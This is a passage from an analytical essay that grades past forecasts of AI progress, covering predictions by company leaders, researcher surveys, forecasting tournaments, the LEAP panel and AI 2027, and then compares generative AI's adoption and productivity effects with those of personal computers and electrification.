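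Leaders also know things that outsiders don't. This may explain why they are confident that progress will continue, but there is little sign that it helps them choose dates. According to Fortune, Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model before customers could. Such knowledge would presumably help most with forecasts about a leader's own company over the next few months. Amodei's 90% was such a forecast, if he meant Anthropic, and the wait was at least twice as long as he said. Schmidt, who stopped running Google in 2011, came much closer on mathematics.

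Seeing an ability in the laboratory could even lead company leaders to predict dates that are too early, if they forget how long a release takes. But that can't explain why the forecast about Anthropic's code was wrong, since the company's engineers didn't have to wait for a release.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield a more innocent explanation, that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies that bet on them. The heads of the biggest companies expected AGI within a few years, but in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. Armstrong's older forecasts show a similar split between AGI researchers and others in the field.

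Amodei's career fits this account. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to see that models improve steadily with more computation and data, and that many people inside and outside the company disagreed. Several of the group later founded Anthropic with him. People who were right about a trend that others doubted will probably trust it again. Selection explains why leaders expect more progress than other researchers do, but it doesn't show who is right, and on mathematics the optimists were right.

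The most likely explanation for the errors is that leaders confused what a model can do with what firms do with it. Schmidt's forecast and OpenAI's forecasts about discovery needed one system to succeed once, and they came true roughly on time or early. The forecast about the industry's code required millions of programmers to change how they work, and it is furthest behind schedule. Zuckerberg predicted only what would happen in some of his own company's projects and allowed up to 18 months, and he was probably right.

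AI wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in 2026, while developers in the JetBrains survey reported 47%. Anthropic sells its models to other companies, so most of that gap must come from how people use them, although Anthropic's staff get some models early and a survey answer is not the same as a count of merged lines. Even at Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than engineers can check it. The company now has another copy of Claude read every proposed change first.

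This explanation doesn't cover Musk's forecasts about superintelligence, which were only about capability and were still too early. He has been setting dates one or two years ahead since 2015, when he promised complete autonomy for Tesla's cars. Amodei at least attached a probability to his forecast of powerful AI, and admitted that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him.

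## Did researchers, professional forecasters and sceptics do better?

Company leaders' predicted dates have tended to be too early. Since 2022, researchers, professional forecasters and sceptics outside the companies have mostly expected AI to gain abilities more slowly than it did, above all in mathematics, and their errors have often been much larger.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who had just found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's study, emailed leading AI scientists to ask when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. She got 352 replies. The main result for each milestone is the median of the years by which the researchers thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it.

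In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared these dates with events up to early 2023. Six milestones had come sooner than predicted and six were late. The only result outside the researchers' 90% intervals was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still could not beat the best people. This is a very good record for forecasts made before modern language models existed.

Grace put the same questions to 738 researchers in the summer of 2022, and the new answers were far less accurate. By the time Alexander checked, nine milestones had been reached, all earlier than predicted, and eight fell outside the 90% intervals.

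| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a history essay for secondary school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by early 2023 |
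| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

AI had already met some of these milestones when the researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted them. Grace had reused the old questions to keep the two surveys consistent, and respondents may have assumed that she meant something harder. But ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

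Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years rather than a date, so a task that sounds moderately hard is always "five to ten years away." If researchers had kept to fixed dates, their forecasts would not have changed between 2016 and 2022. If they had kept giving the same number of years, the predicted dates would have moved six years later. The median shift was three years. This habit could make an answer of "five to ten years" look prescient when given in 2016 but foolish when given in 2022.

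The 2016 survey also looks worse now than it did when Alexander graded it. In 2023 he could grade only the milestones that AI had reached or that were already due, which left out the most distant forecasts. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2066, about forty years too late. The 2022 group did much better on this question but was still off by more than a decade.

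*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest of these surveys, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023. They got answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Each researcher estimated when AI could feasibly do four tasks from a list of 39. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it wanted to, so the forecasts are about capability, not use. Each answer gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

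The researchers also answered one of two questions about human work as a whole:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier over the next year, during which ChatGPT was released. The questions about tasks and occupations describe almost the same event, since an occupation is made up of tasks, yet the 2023 answers are 69 years apart. The wording of the task question also affected the answers. Researchers put the event 17 years away when asked to name the year in which its chance would reach 50%, but 34 years away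 when asked to give probabilities for fixed years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the fact that optimists are more likely to enter the field. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates. If a change of wording can move the answer by decades, the median year from one of these surveys gives only a rough idea of how far off a milestone is.

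Rough impressions can still be badly wrong. One of the 39 tasks was to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The 2023 researchers expected this to take 27 years, or until about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and got 1,580 responses, according to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Their median date for the same kind of problem was about 2054, according to Todd.

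AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after that survey. The researchers had expected it to take about 29 years, so it took about 6% of the time they predicted. AI solved many other open problems around the same time, so one lucky success can't explain the error. The predicted date also seems to have moved four years later between the two surveys, even though AI was improving quickly, but that might be because the two figures were calculated differently.

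### The 2022 tournament

AI researchers know the technology but have little practice at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, they answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, with incentives for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

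Four of the questions were about what AI would achieve on specific tests. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual results were, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
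| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' probability was also well below the 8% and 16% that Christiano and Yudkowsky had settled on.

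A reader who had trusted the two groups equally can use the ratio of their probabilities to decide how much to trust each now, as Christiano did for his bet. The ratios in the four rows are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models produced all of them. If they count as a single surprise, the experts deserve only two to four times as much weight as the superforecasters. If they were independent, the ratios could be multiplied together to give about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts.

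Over all 38 questions in the tournament, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. People who work on a technology may expect more from it, which would have made the AI specialists more accurate and the climate specialists less so.

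Individual forecasters from both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did not beat the trend rule either, although a median is usually much more accurate than a single person's forecast. The choice of questions somewhat favoured the rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

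Participants in the tournament argued for four months and could learn from one another, but neither side moved the other's views on the long-term threats much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of those threats, so good short-term forecasters can't settle that argument. One AI question still open is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by 2030. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

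### The LEAP panel

The institute started a longer-running exercise, known as LEAP, in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 339 experts for monthly surveys, among them highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The experts expected much slower progress than company leaders did. They considered three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The experts gave this scenario a 23% chance on average. They gave an average of 28% to a "slow" scenario, in which AI hardly improves on what it could do in 2025. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while another thought there was "wide consensus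 on the rapid evolution of AI".

Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his October 2026 comparison of forecasters draws largely on the panel's questions. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Quantity | Forecasts | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, 2030 | Todd 97%, median expert 75%, median member of the public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
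| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or gives substantial help, by 2030 | Median expert 20% | Happened in September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Median expert 3.4 hours, superforecaster 3.5 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
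| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters underestimated progress most on FrontierMath. AI could solve 19% of its problems when the experts answered, and only 23% of the experts expected AI to reach 90% by the end of 2030. Todd, who considered himself more bullish than most, expected a gain of 13 points from the same starting point by the end of 2026. The gain had reached 75 points more than three months before that date.

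The experts' programming forecasts were also too low, though it is hard to say by how much. In late 2025 the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast for 2030 therefore came true about five years early. But a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. A score based on so few problems is very uncertain, and it can change when the organisers replace the problems. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, presumably on a different set.

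Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. In the LEAP data, experts' forecasts differ clearly from the public's, but superforecasters' are usually only a little lower than experts'. New drugs were an exception. Superforecasters expected 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 to come from drugs that AI had helped discover, while experts expected 25%. The evidence that superforecasters did worse than experts therefore comes mainly from the four questions of 2022.

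Todd also has a view to defend, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He reports his own errors, including a revenue forecast that may turn out to be too high. The larger limitation is that he mostly compares test scores. He agrees that forecasters have been right about employment and economic growth, where they expected little change by now.

Some groups have overestimated test scores too. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. The respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to repair faults in real software, and the best model got 81%. But they underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. OpenAI's o3 model, announced partway through the survey, scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How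 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement.

### How the panel changed its mind

LEAP repeats some questions, so we can see whether panelists change their forecasts. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

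In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts' and nearly caught up. On one question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, with AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037.

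These revisions are modest, although AI had repeatedly beaten the panel's forecasts over the previous nine months. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and almost as many of the rest lowered their answer as raised it. The median expert still expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to beat a very good professional at nine-tenths of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. All these answers predate the autumn's mathematical results.

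The panel's near-term forecasts were out of date within three weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of fast progress, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes month by month how AI might automate programming at the start of 2027 and then improve itself to superintelligence by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI, and Alexander is the writer who had graded Grace's surveys. The story includes many figures so that readers can check it.

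In February 2026, two of the group graded the figures for 2025 and got the pace multiplier of about 0.65 described earlier. By July, with more data, they had raised it to about 0.75.

The multiplier converts the story's dates into new ones:

real wait = wait in the story / pace multiplier

The story came out in April 2025 and put automated programming 21 months later, in January 2027. At 0.65 times the story's pace, automated programming would take about 32 months (21/0.65) and arrive in December 2027. Superintelligence, 33 months away in the story, would arrive in the middle of 2029. At 0.75 times the pace, the two dates would be August 2027 and the end of 2028.

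The average hides large differences, as *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* shows:

| Item | In the story | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% | 0.2 |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion, starting from $300 billion in April 2025 | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.3 |
| Time horizon on programming tasks | A chart that contained an error | Behind the chart | 0.66 |
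| The same, with the error corrected | The curve the group had intended | On the curve | 1.04 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |

*The first two paces are simple calculations from the figures in the row.*

Revenue then grew much faster than forecast. The story has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's annual revenue rate that month was about $65 billion, according to Todd. One of the items that moved more slowly than forecast was an estimate of how much AI speeds up research on AI software. It fell behind mainly because the group decided that its starting value for early 2025 had been too high, not because it had misjudged the change since then.

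A multiplier below 1 doesn't mean that the group expected everything to happen sooner than it did. The story depicts the year they thought most likely, but each of them thought AI would probably arrive after 2027. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so events will usually happen later than in a story set in that year.

Kokotajlo's own dates have moved earlier quickly. He forecasts when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. At the start of 2026, his median was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons had kept growing at the faster rate seen since 2024. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave November 2027.

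Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right about how much of this was due to AI's help, AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without that help. In *AI 2027*, progress speeds up by that much five months later. Less than three months earlier, the group had run its own computer model with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of any member's. The model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

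Even the most famous forecast of fast AI progress was too slow on the development that mattered most to its scenario. This finding is tentative because it comes from one company and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence.

Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021 before ChatGPT, gives a longer record. Nardo (2026) reviewed it in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and found that the technical forecasts had mostly held up. Kokotajlo had foreseen chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI assistants that act on a user's behalf, and he was close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. His forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo thinks people like Kokotajlo did well by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts even when the result sounded like science fiction, a method with no obvious equivalent for elections.

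### The sceptics

It is easier to be right when predicting that something will not happen by a certain date than when predicting that it will, as Brooks's scorecard showed. Anyone who had doubted all five claims that AI Forecast Ledger has settled would have been right about four, so a better test of sceptics is whether they doubted the right claims.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, has made enough dated statements to grade:

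| Marcus's statement | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022: GPT-4 will still invent facts and make foolish mistakes, and it will not be AGI | All true of the model OpenAI released in March 2023 | Hit |
| March 2024: no massive advance that year, and no robust cure for invented facts | Models kept inventing facts, but the first reasoning model arrived in September | Half right |
| April 2024: an offer to bet Elon Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Musk did not take the bet and would have lost it | Hit |
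| On Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of AI mathematicians within a year: "pure fantasy" | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after the forecast | Miss |

The Navier–Stokes solution came two months after Schmidt's year had run out, which is too close for Marcus's "pure fantasy" to be a fair description of the forecast. Marcus was more accurate than several company leaders about reliability and the arrival of human-level AI. He went wrong on a task where a model can try many times and someone can check the answer. He was a good guide for a business deciding in 2023 whether to let a chatbot answer customers unsupervised, but Schmidt would have been a better one for a mathematician planning the next few years of research.

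The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute made a similar mistake in June 2025, when he said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to the Millennium Prize problems. At least one LEAP panelist gave this as a reason for a low forecast.

Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, doubted that AI could do his job. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said that this had probably been true at the time but no longer was. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, and in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, so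 he has an interest in their success, but the tournament's scores are public. His description of AI in 2025 was accurate. He doubted its prospects because he believed language models were poor at producing new insights, and he dropped that belief when they began to solve open problems in mathematics.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes his errors to two causes, which seem to apply to many other people too. First, he was unsure which trend to extend. AI began to improve faster in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old pace and the new one, but AI kept improving at the new pace. Second, he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

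The LEAP forecast for time horizons shows the same caution a year later. It began at 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and looked 255 days ahead, to the end of the year. Each of the doubling times that METR had published in January leads to a different answer, if horizons at 80% success grow as fast as those at 50%:

| Period METR measured | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 hours |
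| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 11 hours |

The median expert's 3.4 hours is slightly below the slowest of the three, and Todd's six hours is close to the middle one. In the spring of 2026, most of the panel was still forecasting as if the acceleration had never happened or was about to end. They had some reason to, since a trend measured over two years is weaker evidence than one measured over seven, but their forecasts went against the most recent data.

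Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores on an ordinary scale. Suppose a model's score has just risen from 2% to 4%. Someone who counts points sees a gain of two, and expects a step of the same size to take a model from 10% to 12%. Someone who counts doublings expects it to go from 10% to 20%. If the first step took six months, the two ways of counting give very different forecasts for two years after the start:

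adding 2 points every six months: 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%

doubling every six months: 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32%

Doubling can't go on for long, because two more steps would take the score to 128%. A scale that works for all scores is the odds, the share of problems a model solves divided by the share it fails. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1/49 to 1/24, and so does going from 10% to 20%, from 1/9 to 1/4. Going from 10% to 12% raises them by only about a fifth. A model that starts at 20% and keeps doubling its odds scores 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. Its score rises slowly at first, then quickly, and slows only near the top, so a forecaster who adds points is most likely to be wrong while the score is still low.

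The experts seem to have forecast progress on LiveCodeBench Pro by adding a few percentage points each year. The best models had solved about 7% of the hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, a gain of seven points in the first year and about five in each year after that.

The choice of scale explains much less of the error on FrontierMath. AI already scored 19% when the experts made their forecasts, and by the end of 2025 it had reached 40%. Continuing at that rate would take it to about 76% by September 2026 if points are added, or about 80% if the odds are multiplied, and both are far above what people predicted. The median expert had expected a gain of about ten points a year, but AI gained 21 in roughly five months, so the error here was in the speed they expected.

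Neither cause fully explains the forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems, which have no score to extrapolate. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. He had assumed that problems needing an idea nobody has had are much harder for AI than hard problems whose answers somebody already knows, such as those in FrontierMath. LEAP panelists with low forecasts made the same distinction, and one of them, a mathematician, noted that people can spend an entire career on a Millennium Prize problem without solving it.

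Some panelists also discounted fast forecasts because of who had made them. One called Amodei's prediction about code "a fantastic dud", and another recalled how long Musk had been promising self-driving cars. Both were right about those forecasts, but missed dates for software and taxis are weak evidence about mathematics, where a model's progress doesn't depend on finding customers or driving on real roads.

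## Have AI's effects come faster than the computer's did?

Unlike AI's results in mathematics, its effects on work and daily life depend on customers, and economists can count AI users much as the US government once counted computer users. In October 1984 the government's monthly labour survey began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, asked almost the same question about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request. To compare the two technologies at the same age, they dated each from what they considered its first mass-market product.

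| Technology | Counted from | Share of Americans using it, at work or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | 20% after 3 years, 70% after 22 |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | 20% after 2 years, 60% after 7 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 46% after 2 years, 56% after 3, 62% after 3½ |

The AI figures come from the same team's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which covers people aged 18 to 64. AI reached about 60% of them in half the time the internet took.

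AI's lead is smaller and less certain at work. Three years after the IBM PC came out, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. Three years after ChatGPT came out, 41% used generative AI for theirs, according to the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. But the team first estimated that 27% of workers used AI for their job in late 2024, which made the two technologies about equal. It has since raised that estimate to between 31% and 33%, and AI is ahead in the version published in 2026.

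Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reported that 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly, but Bick and colleagues found that 39% had used it for work in the previous week. If the lower figure is right, AI has little or no lead over the PC at work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists two surveys in which use at work is still rising and one in which it has fallen.

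### The starting date and the cost of joining

Three popular computers, including the Apple II, were already on sale in 1977. Counting from that year, computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers, instead of the three years counted from 1981. Bick and colleagues preferred 1981 because the IBM PC was the first computer to sell more than a million units. They disclosed that they had chosen their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

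Gates's comparison starts earlier still, with the microprocessor of 1971, thirteen years before the 1984 survey. A similar starting point for AI might be the deep-learning program that won the image-recognition contest in 2012. Twelve years later, about a third of workers used generative AI. If we count from the technical breakthrough instead of the popular product, the two technologies spread through workplaces at similar speeds.

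People also had to buy much less to start using AI. A computer user in 1984 needed an expensive machine, and an early internet user needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. By 2022, 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access. The difference is clearest outside work, where 34% of people used generative AI after two years and only 5% had used a computer after three.

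Some of AI's speed therefore comes from running on computers and an internet that took decades to build. The low price also makes adoption weaker evidence of value. A firm that bought a computer in 1984 must have expected it to be worth the money, but someone can try a free chatbot out of curiosity.

### What firms report

The US Census Bureau has surveyed businesses about AI since September 2023. It has changed the question twice, so the results form three separate series.

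| What the Bureau asked about | Early result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | 3.8%, autumn 2023 | About 10%, late 2025 |
| AI in any business function | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| "Super Intelligence", formerly AI, in any business function | 24.2%, mid-October 2026 | 25.0%, 1 November 2026 |

The first figure is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles the later series. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the odd wording of the third question follows an executive order. If the first two series are joined, AI use appears to jump in November 2025, but only because the question changed.

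These percentages look low beside the figures for workers because most firms are small. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms had 32% of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that 41% of workers reported using it in the same period. Much of the remaining gap may come from people who use AI at work but whose employers have not adopted it, as once happened with online file storage.

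Firms that don't use AI seem in no hurry to start. According to Stanford's summary of a survey of senior executives in seven countries, only 4% of firms, on balance, expect to go from using no AI to using some in the next three years. These expectations deserve some weight because American firms have forecast their own adoption well over short periods. Around the turn of the year, they expected 22% of firms to be using AI within six months, and 21.5% were using it in mid-July.

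### The productivity paradox

Use is only a first step towards economic effects, which are usually measured by labour productivity, or output per hour worked. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-Up Economist's *Solow’s computer age quote* traced the line to a piece in The New York Times Book Review.

| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour | What was happening |
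|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.4% | Post-war boom; microprocessor on sale only from 1971 |
| 1979–1997 | 1.2% | Personal computers spread |
| 1988–1996 | 0.8% | Offices connect their computers |
| 1995–2004 | About 3% | The web spreads |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | Smartphones spread |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.3% | ChatGPT appears in the third year |

*The periods overlap, and the older figures use slightly different definitions.*

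The first two figures come from *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, and the third comes from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Productivity growth picked up about 24 years after the first microprocessor and 14 years after the IBM PC. In 1985, the PC was as old as ChatGPT is now, and nobody could find its effect in the national figures either.

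Economists have offered several explanations for the delay. One is that official statistics miss improvements in services, such as a bank's convenience to its customers. Another, which Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, examined first, is that computers were not really everywhere, because they made up a small part of the country's capital. Daniel Sichel put numbers on this for 1987 to 1993, as David recounts. Hardware grew by about 17% a year and earned 0.9% of national income, and software grew by 15% and earned 0.7%:

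17 × 0.009 + 15 × 0.007 = 0.26 percentage points of growth a year

So even very rapid growth in computers could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the economy's growth. David accepted the arithmetic but pointed out that it didn't explain why productivity growth had collapsed.

### Electric motors and the J-curve

David's explanation was that a technology with many uses brings its benefits only after people rebuild their workplaces around it. He had made the case in 1990 by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3% of homes had electric light, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

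Factory buildings designed for steam power delayed the gains from electricity. As History News Network describes, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that turned every machine through a system of belts, so owners stacked the floors around it and ran all the machines at the same speed. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few did so before the 1920s, some forty years after the first generating stations.

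David thought computers required similar changes in equipment, skills, management and law, and that these would take decades. He called himself a cautious optimist and warned that a good result was not guaranteed, since firms could spend heavily on methods that brought no benefit. Even with that caution, his comparison has a weakness, because electricity is a famous case only in hindsight. It eventually produced economic gains, but a technology that never did would have looked much the same for its first twenty years.

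The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later used the idea to explain a pattern in measured productivity, which they called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a day. Five of them spend a year reorganising the work around a new system, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five have built something valuable. The next year all 100 return to production, and the new system raises output to 110. Statisticians record growth of about 16%, from 95 to 110, when the real gain was 10%. A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs steeply, like a letter J.

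If AI were producing such a curve across the economy, the first sign would be unusually weak productivity growth. American productivity growth has instead been stronger since 2019 than in the twelve years before. Gains from other causes could still be hiding a dip, which makes the theory hard to test until the upswing arrives.

### AI at the scale of a task and of a country

AI's effects are large in experiments on single tasks. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* summarises three field experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer, in which programmers with an AI assistant submitted 26% more changes to shared code each week. Junior programmers gained most. In a separate experiment, professionals who could use ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40% faster and did them better. But in a 2025 METR trial, sixteen experienced programmers working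 on projects they knew well took 19% longer with the AI tools of that time, though they believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

The national effect also depends on how much work AI touches. Bick and colleagues ask people how many hours they spent using AI in the past week, and how many more they would have needed without it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the results:

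| Share of all US work hours | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with AI's help | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Saved by AI | 1.6% | 2.2% |

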